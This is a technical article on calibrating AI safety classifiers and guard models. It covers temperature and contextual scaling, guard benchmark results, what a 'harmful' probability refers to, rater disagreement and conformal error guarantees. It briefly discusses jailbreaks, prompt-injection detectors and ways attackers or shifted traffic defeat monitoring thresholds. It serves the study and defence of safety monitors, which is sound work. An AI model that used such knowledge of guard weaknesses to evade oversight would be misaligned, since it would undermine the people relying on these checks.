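Temperature scaling, contextual calibration and Platt scaling (when its slope has the usual sign) all apply a strictly increasing function g to the score s. If one message scores higher than another before recalibration, it also does so afterwards, and the same holds for a message and a threshold t:

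s > t exactly when g(s) > g(t)

The original classifier with threshold t therefore flags the same messages as the recalibrated one with threshold g(t). With T = 2.5, for example, a threshold of 0.9 becomes 0.71, and the Equifax question's score falls from 0.97 to 0.80, so it is above the threshold in both cases. Every threshold on one scale has a counterpart on the other, so an operator who recalibrates and then resets the threshold to the old false-positive rate gets the same decisions as before.

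The proof requires g to be strictly increasing. Isotonic regression gives every message on the same step the same score, so the operator can no longer put a threshold between them. *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) mentions a variant that avoids such ties. The proof also requires the same g for every message. Fitting separate temperatures for English and Polish can change whether an English message ranks above a Polish one.

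Shifting the logits can also change which messages a system escalates, if it escalates the least confident verdicts. Temperature scaling keeps the order of confidence, because dividing two logits by T doesn't change which is closer to zero, but a shift can reverse that order. For example, subtracting 1 turns logits of −1 and 2 into −2 and 1, so the message that was the more certain of the two is now the less certain. Their order by probability of harm stays the same, so a rule that escalates everything between two thresholds can still pick the same messages once the operator has moved both thresholds.

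*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), which studies models that label the pixels of an image, makes the same argument about deferring uncertain cases. The best temperatures were 1.19 and 1.35, and using them either left deferral unchanged or made it worse.

For safety classifiers, the argument implies that recalibration can't fix errors on questions like the Equifax one. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions) on 1,472 harmless prompts, many of them about security. One fine-tuned detector gave 32.1% of these prompts a score of at least 0.9. The researchers then tried every threshold from 0 to 1. At every threshold that kept the detector's F1 at 95% or higher on ordinary test data, it flagged an average of at least 22.6% of the harmless security prompts from public sources. A strictly increasing recalibration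 keeps the prompts in the same order, so it could not lower that minimum while meeting the same F1 requirement. Lowering it would take a better ranking, which requires different training or different inputs.

### When recalibration does change decisions

Recalibration matters when the operator can't or doesn't reset the threshold. For example, a company may write "block above 0.9" into a policy and apply it to several harm categories or successive versions of a model. *PIDS-Bench* trained the same detector five times, changing only the random seed, and picked the threshold with the best F1 each time. The five thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although the detectors were almost equally accurate. This is partly because F1 barely changes over much of that range, which makes the choice of the best threshold nearly arbitrary, but a threshold from one copy still has no clear meaning for the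 next.

Calibration also matters when the threshold is based on how bad a missed attack is compared with a false alarm. Suppose a missed attack is 5 times as bad. If p is the probability that a message is harmful, blocking it is worthwhile when 5p > 1 − p, so the threshold is 1/6, or about 0.17. The 200 messages that score 0.20 in the table above exceed this threshold, but only 15% of them are harmful. Blocking them prevents 30 misses, which are as bad as 150 false alarms, but causes 170 false alarms. With calibrated scores, these messages would score 0.15 and the system would allow them. An operator with enough labelled traffic could instead test every threshold and choose the one that leads to the least total harm, without calibrating the scores.

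The last case is combining scores. Suppose guard A gives two messages 0.97 and 0.60, and guard B gives them 0.50 and 0.80. The averages are 0.735 and 0.70, so the first message ranks higher. Recalibrating guard A with T = 2.5 changes its scores to 0.80 and 0.54 and the averages to 0.65 and 0.67, so the second message now ranks higher, although neither guard's own ranking has changed. Calibration also affects the result when a system takes the highest of several category scores, or adds up scores to estimate how many harmful messages it received. In the table, the scores add up to 225, but only 200 messages were harmful.

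### Nine guard models on twelve benchmarks

The baseline study of calibration in guard models is still the one by Liu and colleagues, who tested nine guards on twelve public datasets. All nine can classify responses, and six can also classify prompts.

No guard was well calibrated. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE for prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses, at 11.4%. ECE also varied widely for a single guard, with Llama Guard at 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on another. Most guards missed harmful content more often than they flagged benign content, so their confident mistakes were typically "safe" verdicts on harmful content.

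The averages can mislead because two of the seven prompt datasets contain only harmful prompts. A guard that called everything unsafe with complete certainty would have an ECE of zero on both. Without these two datasets, WildGuard's average ECE rises to 18.1%, and the "permissive" version of Aegis Guard takes first place from it with 15.5%.

Liu and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts that attackers have rewritten to get past safety measures. ECE on these prompts ranged from 34.9% for WildGuard to 69.3% for Llama Guard. On the responses to them, ECE ranged from 12.1% to 30.8% across all nine guards. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on the jailbreak prompts despite its ECE of 34.9%, and the researchers present this as a sign that a guard can classify well and still have unreliable confidence.

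Overconfidence can explain at most about 13 of the 34.9 points of WildGuard's ECE. A guard that was always certain would have an ECE equal to its error rate, and with an F1 of 92.8%, at most about 13% of WildGuard's verdicts can be wrong. If both figures are right, the rest of the ECE must come from correct verdicts that WildGuard gave with too little confidence.

The study then tried to repair the guards without retraining them. This table shows the average ECE, in percent, before and after two of the repairs:

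| Guard | Prompts: original | Temperature | Contextual | Responses: original | Temperature | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |
| Aegis Guard (defensive) | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 |
| Aegis Guard (permissive) | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 |
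| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | – | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38.4 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | – | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |

Temperature scaling helped a little on responses, except for MD-Judge, and hardly at all on prompts. One reason is that Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on a single dataset of 450 prompts and used it everywhere. When they instead fitted it on 100 examples from the same source as the test prompts, Llama Guard's ECE fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0% using the temperature from the 450 prompts. Llama Guard 2 and 3 improved in the same way, but the ECE stayed above 16% for all three models.

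Contextual calibration lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of the six guards, and Liu and colleagues recommend it for prompts when there is no labelled data. WildGuard gave an input containing only a space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction adds 5.3 to the logit of harm for every prompt, which turns a 1% probability of harm into 67%. This shift lowered WildGuard's ECE from 6.3% to 0.1% on one of the two datasets with only harmful prompts, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI Moderation, where most prompts are safe. Without the two harmful-only datasets, contextual calibration helps only two of the six guards, so a guard's score for a blank input seems to be a poor guide to its scores for real prompts.

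A third method, batch calibration, estimates the bias from the guard's average output on a batch of unlabelled messages. It raised the average ECE on prompts for all six guards. If most prompts in a batch are harmful, the average output should lean towards "unsafe", and the method removes this correct signal.

### Building calibration into the guard

More recent work changes the guard itself. Lek and colleagues built LLaDA-Guard on a masked diffusion model, a language model that learns to fill in missing words anywhere in a text. Most guards read a message and predict a label. LLaDA-Guard starts with the label "unsafe", hides some of the message's words and measures how probable the model finds the hidden words. It repeats this with the label "safe". The logit is the difference between the two results:

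z = ln P(text | unsafe) − ln P(text | safe)

The sigmoid of z is the probability of harm if harmful and harmless messages are equally common. By default, the guard repeats the procedure with three random choices of hidden words for each label, so it needs six passes over every message.

The reasoning behind the design is that a guard trained to predict one word can rely on a few suspicious phrases, while LLaDA-Guard has to account for the whole text. When Lek and colleagues revealed prompts a piece at a time, other guards' scores often jumped to near-certainty at a single phrase, while LLaDA-Guard's score changed more gradually.

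LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE of the 13 guards, at 8.75%, as well as the lowest Brier score and log loss. The paper's main comparison is with the largest Qwen3Guard model, at 13.84%, but Llama Guard 3 came much closer, at 9.51%. LLaDA-Guard also had the highest average F1, at 84.9, just ahead of WildGuard's 84.8. Despite its better calibration, it ranked messages slightly less well than Qwen3Guard.

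Lek and colleagues also report an "overconfident error rate", the share of all examples that a guard gets wrong with a confidence above 90%. The Equifax question, at 0.97, would count. ECE can miss these errors. A guard that gives every verdict a confidence of 0.95 and is right 95% of the time has an ECE of zero but an overconfident error rate of 5%. LLaDA-Guard was low on both measures, while Qwen3Guard was substantially higher on both. However, a developer can easily lower the overconfident error rate without fixing any mistakes. A temperature of 2.5 would lower the Equifax question's confidence to 0.80 and remove it from the count, but the service would still block the question at a threshold of 0.5.

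Pham and colleagues kept the usual design but changed the training. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. Training penalizes their guard when its confidence in one format differs from the average probability it gives the correct label in the other formats. The penalty is larger for overconfidence than for underconfidence.

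They then tested the guard on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or safety policies. Without the penalty, its average ECE was 30%. Temperature scaling reduced this to 18.5%, contextual calibration to 15.3% and the penalty to 7.9%. The average F1 was about 69 with or without the penalty, so the penalty improved the guard's confidence scores without making its verdicts more accurate.

In the paper, the guard could also pass uncertain cases on for review. With the penalty, it kept 73% to 78% of cases on each benchmark, compared with 34% to 42% without. The version without the penalty had a higher F1 on the cases it kept. Since the two versions kept different shares, the comparison doesn't show which is better at identifying its own mistakes.

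### Token probabilities and stated confidence

*Safety-Flag* separately measures calibration and how well confidence scores distinguish mistakes from correct verdicts. It gave six general-purpose models about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven benchmarks. For each verdict, it recorded the token probability and the model's stated confidence. To test how well these scores pick out mistakes, it ranked the verdicts from most to least confident and computed the error rate among the top 1%, 2% and so on. The average of these error rates is called AURC, and lower is better.

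| Model | ECE: token | ECE: stated | ECE: token, after temperature scaling | AURC: token | AURC: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 0.088 | 0.038 | 0.048 | 0.067 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 0.105 | 0.037 | 0.082 | 0.097 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 0.086 | 0.051 | 0.096 | 0.102 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 0.166 | 0.035 | 0.137 | 0.152 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 0.040 | 0.048 | 0.246 | 0.305 |
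| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 0.189 | 0.118 | 0.300 | 0.329 |

For all six models, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability but worse at picking out mistakes. An operator who chose between them by expected calibration error (ECE) would pick the worse measure for a review queue.

Choosing a model by ECE can go wrong in the same way. OLMo's token probabilities had a lower ECE than Gemma's (0.127 against 0.168). When a human took over the half of the items on which the model was least confident, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo. OLMo missed 54% of harmful items, and its confidence was a poor guide to which ones it had missed.

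All six models were overconfident. *Safety-Flag* fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and tested it on the other half. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, and they cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. These gains are much larger than most of those Liu and colleagues obtained, probably because the two halves came from the same benchmarks. Temperature scaling did not change any verdicts or the AURC.

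Llama still had the highest ECE after scaling. It flagged 85% of benign items, and temperature scaling can't move a score across 0.5. At T = 9.0, even a logit of 3.5 gives a score of only 0.60, so scaling mostly pulls Llama's scores toward 0.5.

Temperature scaling also removes most of the advantage of stated confidence. After scaling, token probabilities had a lower ECE than stated confidence for every model except OLMo, one of the six, where stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE. *Safety-Flag* did not recalibrate the stated scores. Doing so might have lowered their ECE too, but would not have improved their ranking of messages. An operator who can see token probabilities and has a few hundred labelled messages from the relevant traffic should therefore use token probabilities with a fitted temperature. Stated confidence is a reasonable substitute when the provider hides the probabilities.

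## What the probability is a probability of

The definition of calibration leaves "harmful" undefined. A classifier can be well calibrated for one meaning of the word and far off for another on the same messages. At least five events could fill the gap:

- policy violation: the text breaks a written rule
- objection: a rater, or a given share of raters, would object to the text
- harmful answer: the main model's finished answer will be harmful
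- damage: someone comes to real harm as a result
- correct verdict: the label that this classifier chose is right

Two messages show how far apart these can be. One is a sarcastic insult from a public dataset of online comments, "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", which 59% of its raters called toxic. The other is a request for instructions to build a weapon. Suppose users send both to a chatbot that refuses the weapon request. Apart from the 0.59, the probabilities below are rough guesses:

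| Event | Sarcastic insult | Weapon request |
|---|---|---|
| The message violates a policy | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| A randomly chosen rater objects | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| The finished answer is harmful | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Damage follows | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| A verdict of "harmful" is correct | depends on what counts as correct | depends on what counts as correct |

A score of 0.97 for the weapon request is about right as the probability that the request violates policy, but nearly 50 times too high as the probability that the model gives a harmful answer. An operator who suspends accounts for asking about weapons needs the first probability, while one who wants to cut off dangerous answers needs the second, because there is no reason to interrupt a refusal.

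Most safety classifiers are meant to prevent damage, but developers can rarely train one to predict damage, because almost nobody finds out what a message led to. They train it to predict one of the other events instead. That event can't be "correct verdict" alone, because a verdict can only be correct about some other event.

The probability of objection can mean the chance that one rater objects or the chance that most of a panel objects, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose 60% of all possible raters would object to a comment. The chance that one randomly chosen rater objects is 0.60. The chance that most of a randomly chosen panel objects is 0.68 for a panel of 5 and 0.98 for a panel of 101. Scores of 0.60 and 0.98 can therefore both be accurate for the same comment and the same population of raters.

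### The events that providers name

OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), which announced its current moderation model, states that the model's scores now more accurately represent the probability that content violates the relevant policies. OpenAI's current guide instead describes a score as the model's confidence that the input contains content in a category. These are the same event if the category descriptions are the policy. The guide also warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, so a high score on a chatbot's reply doesn't mean that the reply is probably harmful.

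A forum version of the announcement, OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, calls the scores "calibrated" and adds that a threshold set for one model should work very similarly with later ones. Customers have little evidence to check this. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports AUPRC for each category, ranging from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, but no calibration figures. AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, so it depends only on how the scores rank the content.

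Software built on these scores can change which event the probability refers to without anyone noticing. *OpenAI Moderation*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes a tool that treats the 13 category scores as calibrated probabilities and uses the highest as the overall score. Suppose a message scores 0.4 for hate, 0.4 for harassment and 0 for everything else. If the scores are accurate, the probability that the message breaks at least one rule is 0.4 when the two violations always occur together and 0.8 when they never do. The tool reports 0.4 in both cases, which is below its default threshold of 0.5.

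Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores comments for toxicity. Its *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online* defines the score as the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic. The service is still widely used but will close on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Perspective's training fits this definition. According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), 3 to 10 raters labelled each training comment, and the target was the share who objected, as it was for Bielik Guard. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes training with logistic loss, so the ideal score is the chance that a randomly chosen rater would object.

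Perspective's advice to moderators gives its scores two meanings. In a copy of its documentation on modsys, a score of 0.9 means that 9 out of 10 people would consider the comment toxic, but scores between 0.3 and 0.7 mark comments "about which the model is uncertain". A score of 0.5 could therefore mean that the model confidently predicts an even split among readers, or that it is uncertain whether nearly everyone or nearly no one would object.

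In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) doubt that Perspective's score matches any real quantity, including agreement among raters. Jigsaw's public definition requires a toxic comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave the discussion, but Jigsaw told raters that either one was enough. Jigsaw also normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic. On that scale, a score of 0.8 means the odds that a comment is toxic are 4 to 1. If only 10% of a forum's comments are toxic, the odds for the same comment are 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31.

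Other providers return a severity, which is not the probability of any of the five events. Azure's filter for OpenAI models sorts content into four levels from safe to high, according to an answer on Microsoft Q&A. AWS's *Score definitions* describes a severity score with six possible values from 0 to 1. The score measures how strongly the content matches a category, not how sure the model is. A score of 0.8 from AWS therefore means something different from a score of 0.8 from OpenAI. For personal data, AWS instead returns a confidence score, which measures how certain the model is that the data is present.

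Google Cloud returns a probability and a severity separately. The probability is that the content belongs to a harm category, which is closest to the probability of a policy violation. AssemblyAI's *How do content moderation severity scores work* instead describes giving each of three severity levels a probability, with the three probabilities adding up to 1. If the highest level gets 0.6 and the middle one 0.3, the content has a 0.9 probability of reaching at least the middle level, and the operator can block it on that basis.

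The event a score refers to can vary within one product. According to Sightengine's *What do the confidence scores returned by the API mean*, an image score reflects the probability that the image contains a type of content, while a text score reflects how likely someone is to find the text problematic.

### Disagreement among raters and the risk of a costly decision

Many operators send a message to a human reviewer when the classifier's score is close to 0.5. They may do this to have people settle contested cases or to avoid serious mistakes. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tests whether one confidence score can serve both purposes.

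The study audited an anonymous commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. It used 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, a dataset that records the share of raters who called each comment toxic, and deliberately included many comments on which raters were divided. For each comment, the model answered one question about toxicity and nine narrower ones. Yadav then compared two measures of doubt:

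- the model's own confidence, where doubt is highest if the toxicity score p is 0.5: 1 − |2p − 1|
- the spread over sub-questions, which is the average uncertainty of the answers about severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults, attacks on identity and sexual content

The spread is high when several of the six answers are close to 0.5. It doesn't measure how much the answers differ from each other, and it comes from a single model, unlike disagreement among several classifiers.

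The first test was to identify the quarter of comments on which raters disagreed most. The model's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, while the spread had an AUROC of 0.75. The model confidently scored the sarcastic insult about the brain 0.96, though 41% of raters did not call it toxic. In a natural sample, comments that scored 0.97 had been called toxic by only 49% of raters on average.

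For the second test, Yadav set the cost of leaving up a toxic comment at 5, removing a harmless one at 1 and human review at 0.5. The table shows the cost, averaged over every possible share of comments sent to review:

| Comments sent to review first | Cost |
|---|---|
| Best possible order | 0.417 |
| Toxicity score closest to 0.5 | 0.504 |
| Recalibrated score closest to the cost threshold | 0.504 |
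| Highest spread over sub-questions | 0.542 |
| Random order | 0.546 |
| Recalibrated score closest to 0.5 | 0.554 |

The model's own confidence was the better guide to high-loss errors, though it achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over random order. The spread was almost useless. If half the raters find a comment toxic, removing it has an expected loss of 0.5, the same as reviewing it, so review gains nothing. Review reduces expected loss most for comments that about 17% of raters find toxic, where leaving the comment up and removing it both have an expected loss of 0.83.

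Confidence worked here largely because the model was miscalibrated. It overstated toxicity so much that a score of 0.5 corresponded to 24% of raters calling a comment toxic, which happens to be close to the 17% where review is most useful. After recalibration, a score of 0.5 meant an even split among raters, and escalating the comments closest to that score was worse than choosing at random. An operator who improves the calibration without changing the escalation rule could therefore make the system more expensive. Yadav repeated the test with 15 combinations of costs. Confidence worked better than the spread in all 12 combinations where a missed toxic comment cost at least three times as much as a wrong removal, but the spread worked better when a missed toxic comment cost only twice as much.

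The AUROC of 0.75 also does not hold across datasets and models. On 435 comments that several models scored, the audited model's spread had an AUROC of 0.61 and its confidence 0.56. For Perspective, confidence did better than the spread, at 0.75 against 0.68. On a hate-speech dataset from another platform, the AUROC of the audited model's spread fell to 0.52. The choice of sub-questions matters too. Yadav also tried the uncertainty of three answers about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targets a person. These questions seem closer to what divides raters, but the AUROC was again only 0.52. An operator who wants to find contested content needs some comments from its own platform with several ratings each, to check which questions work there.

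### When a share of raters stands in for a probability

Yadav's cost calculation treats the insult as having a 59% chance of being toxic, which the paper acknowledges is a modelling choice. If toxicity were an unknown fact, more evidence would move the probability towards 0 or 1, but asking another thousand people about the insult would only give a more precise estimate of the share who object. Likewise, about half the raters would object to each evenly split comment, so the cost of 0.5 for removing one doesn't mean that half of such removals are mistakes.

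The share is also an estimate from a small sample. If 6 of 10 raters object, the share in the population they come from could plausibly be from about 31% to 83%. With three raters, the only possible values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Raters can also split because some were careless rather than because the comment was difficult, and the share alone doesn't show which.

Even a precise share describes only the group of people who gave the ratings. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that raters disagreed in some way on 85% of comments, and lists personal experience of harassment among the factors that affect ratings. If a platform's users differ from the raters in such ways, a score that is accurate for the raters can be wrong for the users.

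Reading the score as a share of raters can work fairly well within a familiar population. In Yadav's test of calibration against rater shares, Perspective had an expected calibration error of 8.8% on the 435 shared comments. That is better than Hartmann and colleagues' criticism suggests, but Perspective had trained on this dataset.

### Predicting the finished answer

To predict harmful answers, a classifier needs labels that depend on what the protected model would do. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, get them by sampling. The protected model writes the first few tokens of an answer and then finishes that answer 16 times, with some randomness. A judge model labels each version safe or unsafe, and the risk target is the unsafe share:

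risk target = unsafe continuations / 16

If 4 of the 16 continuations are unsafe, the target is 0.25. A weapon request whose answer starts with a refusal should get a target near 0, however dangerous the request is. Sixteen continuations give a rough estimate. These targets typically differed by 0.07 from targets based on 128 continuations, and in 3.6% of cases the two fell on opposite sides of the threshold.

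ProbGuard is a language model that learns to predict this share, so it doesn't generate the continuations when in use. Its inputs are the prompt and the 50 most probable tokens at each step of the answer so far. Huang and colleagues trained it with logistic loss and tested it after the first ten tokens of the answer, with three protected models and three sets of prompts. Its ECE ranged from 0.7% to 9.9% across the nine combinations. On average, its ECE was 72% lower than the best of 13 other methods, and its Brier score was 80% lower. These Brier scores compare the prediction with the unsafe share instead of with 0 or 1, so a perfect predictor would score 0 even when some continuations are safe and others are unsafe.

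Much of this advantage probably comes from the choice of event. The other guards mostly score the text they are given, and the test counts a score of 0.97 for a weapon request as an error if the model then refuses. The same guard can therefore look well or badly calibrated depending on which model it protects. On one set of prompts, ShieldGemma had an ECE of 15.4% with Qwen3-8B and 5.7% with Gemma 2.

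A further comparison supports this explanation. Huang and colleagues trained a version of ProbGuard on the same targets but gave it only the tokens, without the probabilities of the alternatives. Its ECE was lower than the full version's for Qwen (1.8% against 2.5%), about the same for Gemma and higher for Llama (4.1% against 2.8%). Training on the right target seems to matter more than the token probabilities, whose value Huang and colleagues emphasise.

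The judge model produced both the training and test targets, so the calibration results don't measure its errors. On a separate set of answers labelled by the dataset's creators, the judge caught 94.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe ones. At that false-positive rate, a prompt with no real risk would have an average target of 0.058, more than twice ProbGuard's ECE for Qwen on that dataset. GPT-5, judging the same answers, flagged 41.4% of those labelled safe. Some of that gap may reflect a stricter definition of harm, so even a prediction about the finished answer depends on whose policy decides what counts as harmful.

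The prediction also covers only one answer. If a request has a 0.02 chance of a harmful answer and a user sends it 50 times, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 0.64, assuming the attempts are independent.

### Confidence that the verdict is correct

A classifier can be confident in its judgments even when people disagree with them. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional* (Pal, 2026) used a classifier to judge whether twelve chat models had complied with harmful requests, and one person re-checked about 80 replies from each model. Agreement between the classifier and the reviewer ranged from 0.71 to 0.91 on Cohen's κ, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation between this agreement and the classifier's average confidence was only 0.31 and not statistically significant.

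With twelve models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.75, so the result is weak evidence that confidence is uninformative. The correlation is also between per-model averages, so within each model's replies the classifier could still be more confident in its correct verdicts than in its mistakes, as Gemma was in *Safety-Flag*.

Pal's clearer finding is that agreement was lower for models that complied more often, with a correlation of −0.96. The smallest Qwen model had the lowest agreement, and 31% of its replies to jailbreak prompts were neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer. The classifier and the reviewer may apply different definitions of compliance to such replies, and a confidence score can't resolve that difference.

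## Conformal sets and thresholds with error guarantees

An operator who doesn't trust a classifier's probabilities can choose an acceptable error rate and then use labelled data to find cut-offs that meet it. Conformal prediction does this by giving each message a set of labels that contains the correct one with a probability the operator picks in advance. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) presents it as a way to turn any rough measure of uncertainty into a rigorous one. The guarantee holds even for a terrible classifier, although the sets are then useless.

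### From a score to a set of labels

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs n labelled messages that the classifier did not train on. Let p be the classifier's score for harm and α the error rate that the operator accepts.

1. For each labelled message, compute the misfit, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. This is 1 − p for a harmful message and p for a benign one.
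2. Sort the misfits from lowest to highest and take the k-th, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Call this value q.
3. For a new message, include each label whose misfit is at most q.

With 99 labelled messages and α = 0.1, k is 90. The new message also has a misfit for its correct label, though the operator can't see it. If the messages are exchangeable, meaning that the order of the old and new ones carries no information, this misfit is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 are sorted. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case it is at most q and the correct label is in the set. This holds however the classifier computed p, but it can fail if changed traffic or an attacker makes new messages unlike the labelled ones.

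With two labels, step 3 amounts to two cut-offs on the score:

- "harmful" is in the set if p ≥ 1 − q
- "safe" is in the set if p ≤ q

The cut-offs overlap when q is above 0.5 and leave a gap when it is below 0.5:

| | Safe only | Harmful only | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker classifier, q = 0.6 | p below 0.4 | p above 0.6 | both labels |
| Stronger classifier, q = 0.3 | p up to 0.3 | p from 0.7 | neither label |

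An operator with one classifier and one pair of cut-offs sees at most three of the four possible outputs, because an overlap and a gap can't both occur. The Equifax question, at 0.97, gets "harmful only" in both rows.

"Both" means the score is not extreme enough to rule out either label at the chosen error rate. Such a set always contains the correct label but does not identify which label that is, so these messages are natural candidates for escalation.

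"Neither" is odder, since every message is either harmful or safe and an empty set is therefore always wrong. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, trace empty sets to two causes. The message may be an anomaly that fits no class, or the classifier may separate the classes so well that the operator could have asked for a lower error rate. With a single score, the operator can't tell which cause produced an empty set. Sadinle and colleagues suggest either relaxing the cut-offs until there is no gap between them or using an ordinary classifier's verdict for scores in the gap.

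*Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) allows the simpler convention of assigning everything in the gap to class 0. If class 0 means "safe", the system lets all of these messages through. The guarantee still holds because any harmful messages in the gap already count as misses, but a cautious operator would escalate them. An empty set is stronger evidence of novelty if the classifier compares a message with several known groups. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) similarly computes separate conformal scores for each known source of jailbreaks, so that a new source can stand out.

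### The set contains no new information about the message

The cut-offs are the same for every message, so two messages with the same score always get the same set. The operator can't use a conformal set to distinguish the Equifax question from a real attack that also scores 0.97, but does gain a statement about how often the sets are right.

Angelopoulos and Bates stress that the sets' usefulness depends mainly on the score. Suppose a classifier's scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the operator wants to cover 90% of harmful messages and 90% of benign ones. The cut-offs end up near 0.1 and 0.9, and about 80% of messages get both labels. The guarantee holds even though the sets give no information about whether any message is harmful.

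Saturated scores cause a similar problem. If a guard scores 20% of harmful messages at exactly 0, guaranteeing at most 10% misses requires a cut-off of 0 for "harmful". Every set then contains "harmful", and the system can't clear any message.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) separates the effect of the detector from that of the calibration rule in an experiment on tool calls by AI agents. It tested an attack in which the untrusted text does not reappear word for word in the call. Using a detector better suited to this attack reduced the rate of excessive interventions from 84% to 64%, while the same calibration rule kept the risk within its budget.

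### All traffic, one class or one message

The guarantee derived above is an average over all traffic, which Sadinle and colleagues call total coverage. It can be worthless when harm is rare. In the service where 100 of 1,000,000 daily messages are harmful, a procedure that always returned "safe only" would have 99.99% total coverage but miss every harmful message.

The problem also occurs at less extreme base rates. In one of Sadinle and colleagues' examples, one class makes up 95% of cases, and the two classes follow bell curves whose averages are two standard deviations apart. At a total coverage of 96%, the best possible rule covers 99.3% of the common class but only 32% of the rare one.

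The remedy is to calibrate each class separately, using only harmful examples to set the cut-off for "harmful" and only benign examples to set the cut-off for "safe". The resulting class-specific coverage limits the false-negative rate for the harmful class, which a calibrated probability alone does not do.

Each cut-off now depends only on the order of the scores within one class, so temperature scaling would leave every set unchanged, and margins work just as well as calibrated probabilities. *Learning Confidence Sets using Support Vector Machines* (2018) uses this to build such sets with an SVM, without estimating the probability of either class.

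Class-specific coverage still doesn't make a "harmful only" set trustworthy. Suppose the operator of the million-message service asks for 90% coverage of harmful messages and 99.9% coverage of benign ones. The filter already achieves both, so both cut-offs can sit at its existing threshold. Four error rates then describe the same day of traffic:

| Error rate | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sets among all messages | 1,010 of 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
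| Missed messages among harmful ones | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Harmful messages among those allowed | 10 of 998,910 | 0.001% |
| Harmless messages among those labelled "harmful only" | 1,000 of 1,090 | 92% |

Both coverage guarantees hold, but 92% of the "harmful only" sets are wrong. A vendor that promises "90% coverage" should therefore say which messages the 90% refers to.

None of these guarantees applies to an individual message. The Equifax question gets the same score each time someone sends it, so if its set is "harmful only", the set is wrong every time, even though coverage of benign messages as a whole can still be 99.9%. Sadinle and colleagues cite a proof that, for continuous inputs, only a procedure that always returns every label can guarantee coverage for each individual input without assumptions about the data.

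Calibrating by group of messages is a workable compromise. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the basic method tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy ones too often. An operator who can recognise a hard group, such as questions about security, can calibrate on that group alone. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* calibrates separately for each role a field in a tool call can have. But each group then needs enough labelled examples of its own.

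### How many harmful examples a guarantee needs

A low limit on misses requires many harmful examples. The cut-off for "harmful" is the k-th lowest misfit among n harmful examples, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If k is larger than n, no such misfit exists, and the guarantee holds only if every set includes "harmful". To avoid this, n + 1 must be at least 1/α. Limiting misses to 0.1% therefore requires at least 999 labelled harmful examples.

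With exactly 999 harmful examples, the cut-off is the lowest score any of them received. If one of them scores 0.001, the system can clear only messages that score below 0.001. A benign message that a reviewer mislabelled as harmful can have the same effect.

Where one message in 10,000 is harmful, collecting 999 harmful examples by random sampling means labelling about 10 million messages. Labelling only messages that the filter has flagged takes much less work, but that sample leaves out the harmful messages that the filter misses. The examples should also be separate cases. If the 999 examples are nearly identical messages from 20 attackers, they provide little information about a new attacker's messages.

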